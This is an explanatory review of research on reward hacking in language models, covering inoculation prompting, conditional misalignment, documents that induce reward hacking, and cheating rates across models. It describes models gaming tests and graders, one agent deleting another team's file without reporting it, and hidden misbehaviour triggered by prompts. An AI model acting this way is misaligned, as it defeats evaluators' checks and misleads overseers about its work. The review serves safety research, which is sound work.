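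Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got a similar result without threats. When they told models not to use the specific exploit in each setting, the rate of exploiting fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. They point out that evaluators of real tasks usually can't name the exploit in advance, so instructions on those tasks would probably work less well.

The researchers also tried letting models decline impossible tasks. When the data-entry instructions told models to skip any task they couldn't do, exploit rates in that setting fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. The same approach worked less well on coding problems, and for some companies' models it made no difference overall or slightly increased exploiting. Still, some apparent determination to cheat may come from instructions that seem to demand an answer when no honest one exists.

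### When the instructions permit exploits

A developer could also leave the reward for an exploit in place and change the instructions to allow it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this method on models that learned by imitating examples. It works as follows:

1. The developer identifies an unwanted behaviour in the training examples, such as code written to pass one particular test.
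2. The developer writes an instruction that asks for that behaviour, and checks how strongly it brings the behaviour out in the untrained model.
3. The developer adds the instruction to every training prompt, leaving the flawed answers as they are.
4. The model trains on these altered examples.
5. When people use the finished model, the instruction is gone.

This probably happens because training changes a model only as much as necessary. If the instruction already makes the model write test-specific code, the model can reproduce the examples without becoming more inclined to write such code by default. The name comes from vaccination, since training exposes the model to the unwanted behaviour in a form meant to protect it.

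Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B entirely on exploits, using programming answers that passed the test shown in the prompt by returning a fixed value. A model trained with an inoculation prompt later wrote more correct solutions and fewer exploits than a copy trained on the same answers without one. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model did better than before training, probably because it had still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding C#, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt.

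The wording can matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, a model learned to confirm users' answers to maths problems. Telling it to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct protected it fairly well, but changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. Wichers and colleagues also list several limits. For example, the developer has to know about the exploit before training, and longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

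These experiments used imitation, whereas the Anthropic study of November 2025 used inoculation in RL. Jose and Stastny report that the inoculated models still exploited their tasks but did not become broadly misaligned, and that inoculation was the most reliable remedy tested. They got the same result with Llama. Adding a line such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" kept misalignment close to the level in models that had never learned to exploit.

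This is strong evidence that the meaning a model attaches to an exploit affects what else it learns, because the reward and the loophole were the same with or without the permission. But inoculation doesn't prevent false scores, since an inoculated model can still take the shortcut whenever the test allows it. An evaluator would have to check its passes as carefully as any other model's.

The reverse policy, forbidding an exploit while continuing to reward it, may be the worst choice. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (Jose, 2026) reports that in the Anthropic study, instructions presenting exploits as more misaligned made the wider misbehaviour worse. Jose couldn't reproduce this with imitation learning, so it may be specific to RL. Such conflicts between rules and rewards are common. For example, a developer may prohibit editing the tests but use a flawed scorer that rewards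 it, so the model earns its reward by breaking a rule.

### Whether permission makes exploiting worse

One objection is that a model told to exploit a task will exploit it more. Golechha and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a small Olmo model with six versions of the instructions. The model learned the exploits fastest when the instructions asked for them and slowest when the instructions forbade them. Inoculation also gave no clear protection, and the highest rates in the blackmail and framing tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. But each version had only one run, so chance could explain much of the difference.

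*Countdown-Code* found a different drawback to inoculation. It nearly eliminated exploiting once the instruction was removed, but the model performed worse on the real task. Training with penalties and filtering exploits out of the examples the model imitated before RL both preserved that performance. A model that spends its training on a permitted shortcut gets less practice at the intended task.

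Wichers and colleagues sometimes found that inoculated models complied more with harmful requests. A plausible reason is that the training had repeatedly shown the model obeying a request to do something undesirable.

Recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues described in 2025, is meant to avoid encouraging the exploit. The model makes its attempts under ordinary instructions, or even ones that discourage exploits. Before the update, the developer replaces those instructions with ones that permit the exploit, and the algorithm trains the model as if it had been following them. The permission therefore can't prompt the model to exploit the task during the attempt. Wichers and colleagues say the result shows that using inoculation this way during RL can reduce reward hacking.

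A more serious objection is that inoculation may hide bad behaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used inoculation prompts while training models on bad examples, including insecure code and obvious lies. The models behaved well on standard tests, but some of the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt. This could happen even if the new prompt meant the opposite, so a harmless-sounding prompt could trigger the misbehaviour.

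This could be a practical problem for coding models, because an ordinary request to make the tests pass is quite similar to the inoculation prompts used in these experiments. That is an inference, since Dubiński and colleagues did not test RL on exploitable programming tasks. They found less conditional misbehaviour when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, both of which are closer to how RL works.

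Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* that part of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting arises because researchers train with one prompt and test with another. The model may have tied everything it learned, good and bad, to the training prompt. When Riché and Warncke varied the wording of the inoculation prompt during training, more of the useful behaviour carried over to the tests, but so did more of the unwanted behaviour.

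*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides evidence that inoculation prompts do more than switch the bad behaviour on and off. Strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.3% or less in three base models, more than placebo prompts did. Some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during the test, which shouldn't happen if the prompt only acts as a switch.

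Permitting exploits seems a reasonable safeguard when a developer suspects a loophole but can't find or close it. If the developer can close it, there is no exploit to permit, and the model practices the intended task.

### When models read about exploits

Evaluators' decisions are public, and developers train models on large amounts of public text, so a model might learn from whether evaluators upheld or overturned scores won through exploits. The closest experiment is in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues that Anthropic published in 2025.

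Hu and colleagues generated two sets of documents about a fictional Claude, one in which it often exploits its tasks to maximise reward and one in which it always tries to do what the user wants. Both sets discuss the behaviour without giving examples, so a model couldn't learn it by copying. The researchers trained several of Anthropic's pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a persuasive review of a mediocre phone.

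| Model | Before the documents | After documents in which Claude exploits tasks | After documents in which Claude never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Reading about exploits roughly doubled the exploit rate in these two models, while reading about honest behaviour lowered it by about a quarter. Results for other models were less consistent. One large model didn't exploit more after reading about exploits, and the smallest didn't exploit less after reading about honest behaviour, perhaps because it struggled to stay on task.

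The documents also affected more serious cheating. When the researchers showed Haiku the program that graded its code, including a flaw that would let it overwrite the test, Haiku attempted this in 0.09% of cases after training on the documents about exploits, compared with 0.02% without them. Further training similar to what a commercial model receives eliminated or nearly eliminated these attempts. Smaller effects on flattery and milder exploits sometimes remained.

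Another result suggests that such effects can stay hidden until later training. Some models trained on documents about exploits showed very little interest in reward after further training. But when Hu and colleagues put them through RL that encouraged exploits, they became much more focused on reward than models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

### What a public record might teach

Hu and colleagues' results make it plausible that public records of evaluators' decisions could affect later models, but are far from showing it. The documents described what Claude does, not how evaluators respond. A notice that a score was struck out conveys both that models cheat on this benchmark and that the evaluator doesn't accept it. The experiment can't show which would influence models more.

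The amount of text was also very large. Most of the effect appeared within the first 59 million tokens, which equals about 118,000 correction notices of 500 tokens each. The model would have to read these notices together near the end of its training, rather than scattered through trillions of tokens of other text.

Jose and Stastny show that such documents can also backfire. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents they had written presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debate and approved of its own exploits. They hoped this training would work like an inoculation prompt, but after RL on exploitable tasks, the four runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than those of the models trained without any added documents.

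Their explanation is that pretraining had already linked reward hacking with misbehaviour, and the new documents strengthened that link despite praising reward hacking. When they wrote documents that newly linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, the model did pick up that preference during later RL. If they are right, a contest's announcement that an exploit was clever and legitimate wouldn't necessarily teach a model that exploits are harmless, and might mainly remind it of them.

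OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* addresses the broader worry that models trained on stories about misbehaving AI will act like that AI. Jose and Stastny cite its finding that the effects of training on documents about AI behaviour often don't survive later training or carry over to more realistic tests.

Public records might also change how models behave by changing what they expect evaluators to reward. The late version of o3 broke its promise far less often after reading that graders reward honesty. A model that seeks reward might likewise exploit less if it came to believe from public records that evaluators take back exploited scores, and more if the records showed that exploits kept their scores. Both predictions are inferences from an experiment that used large sets of invented documents about the model's own grader. Even if they are right, a model that behaves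 well only because it expects evaluators to check would have no reason to do so where it doesn't expect them to.

### Why developers' models differ

Current models differ widely in how often they exploit tasks, and these differences might seem to reveal which training policy works. The clearest figures come from the reward-hacking test mentioned earlier, part of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026. The test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated. Faisal explains that the 25 scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in shared file storage. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

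| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. But Google's two models are almost 55 points apart, so the developer alone doesn't predict a model's behavior. Flash models are usually built to be fast and cheap, and Gemini 3.8 also belongs to an earlier generation.

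Outsiders can't tell from the rates which policy caused the differences, because developers don't publish enough about their training to establish which of them penalised exploits, permitted them or repaired their environments. Most developers probably did several of these things. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, for example, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour. It was also expanding its alignment training, so a lower rate in its next model could come from either change.

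Cheating rates can also differ widely between tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The rate at which models took these shortcuts ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in DeepSeek's R1 family. These figures aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because the models were older than those Gray Swan tested and the tasks offered different opportunities to cheat.

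### Correcting past rewards or only future ones

No published experiment appears to compare retroactive with prospective correction. Jose and Stastny's repaired environment is a prospective correction made before training began, so there were no rewarded exploits to overturn. The penalty experiments withdraw rewards before each update, which prevents models from learning to exploit the flaw rather than correcting behavior they have already learned.

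The most relevant evidence on late repairs comes from Dubiński and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made the models misbehave widely, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards the models could answer ordinary questions well, but even after all 10,000 examples they misbehaved again when a prompt asked for the answer as Python code. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model safety training after it had learned to exploit its tasks.

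Mixing good and bad examples had much the same result. When insecure code made up a fifth of its training examples, GPT-4o almost never misbehaved on ordinary questions, but it misbehaved in 22.3% of answers when the prompt asked for code formatting. A pipeline that rewards some exploits among many honest solutions might produce a model with a similar hidden problem.

These results support the earlier warning about repairing an environment and continuing training, but they don't show that returning to an earlier checkpoint is always necessary. The later training used conversations rather than repaired programming tasks, and training on the same kind of task with the loophole closed might well work better.

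A direct test would be fairly simple with a small open model. Researchers could let it learn an exploit and then split the run into two branches. One would return to a checkpoint from before the exploit and retrain with corrected rewards. The other would keep its current weights and continue training in the repaired environment. After the same amount of further training, the researchers would test both models on new tasks with different loopholes and for wider misbehaviour, with some of the misbehaviour tests written to resemble the original environment.

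Testing how public decisions affect models would require another experiment. Researchers could write two sets of documents that describe the same exploits and repaired tasks, and differ only in whether the evaluator also overturned the old scores. If models trained on one set later exploited new tasks more often than models trained on the other, that would be the first direct evidence that retroactive correction itself affects how models behave.
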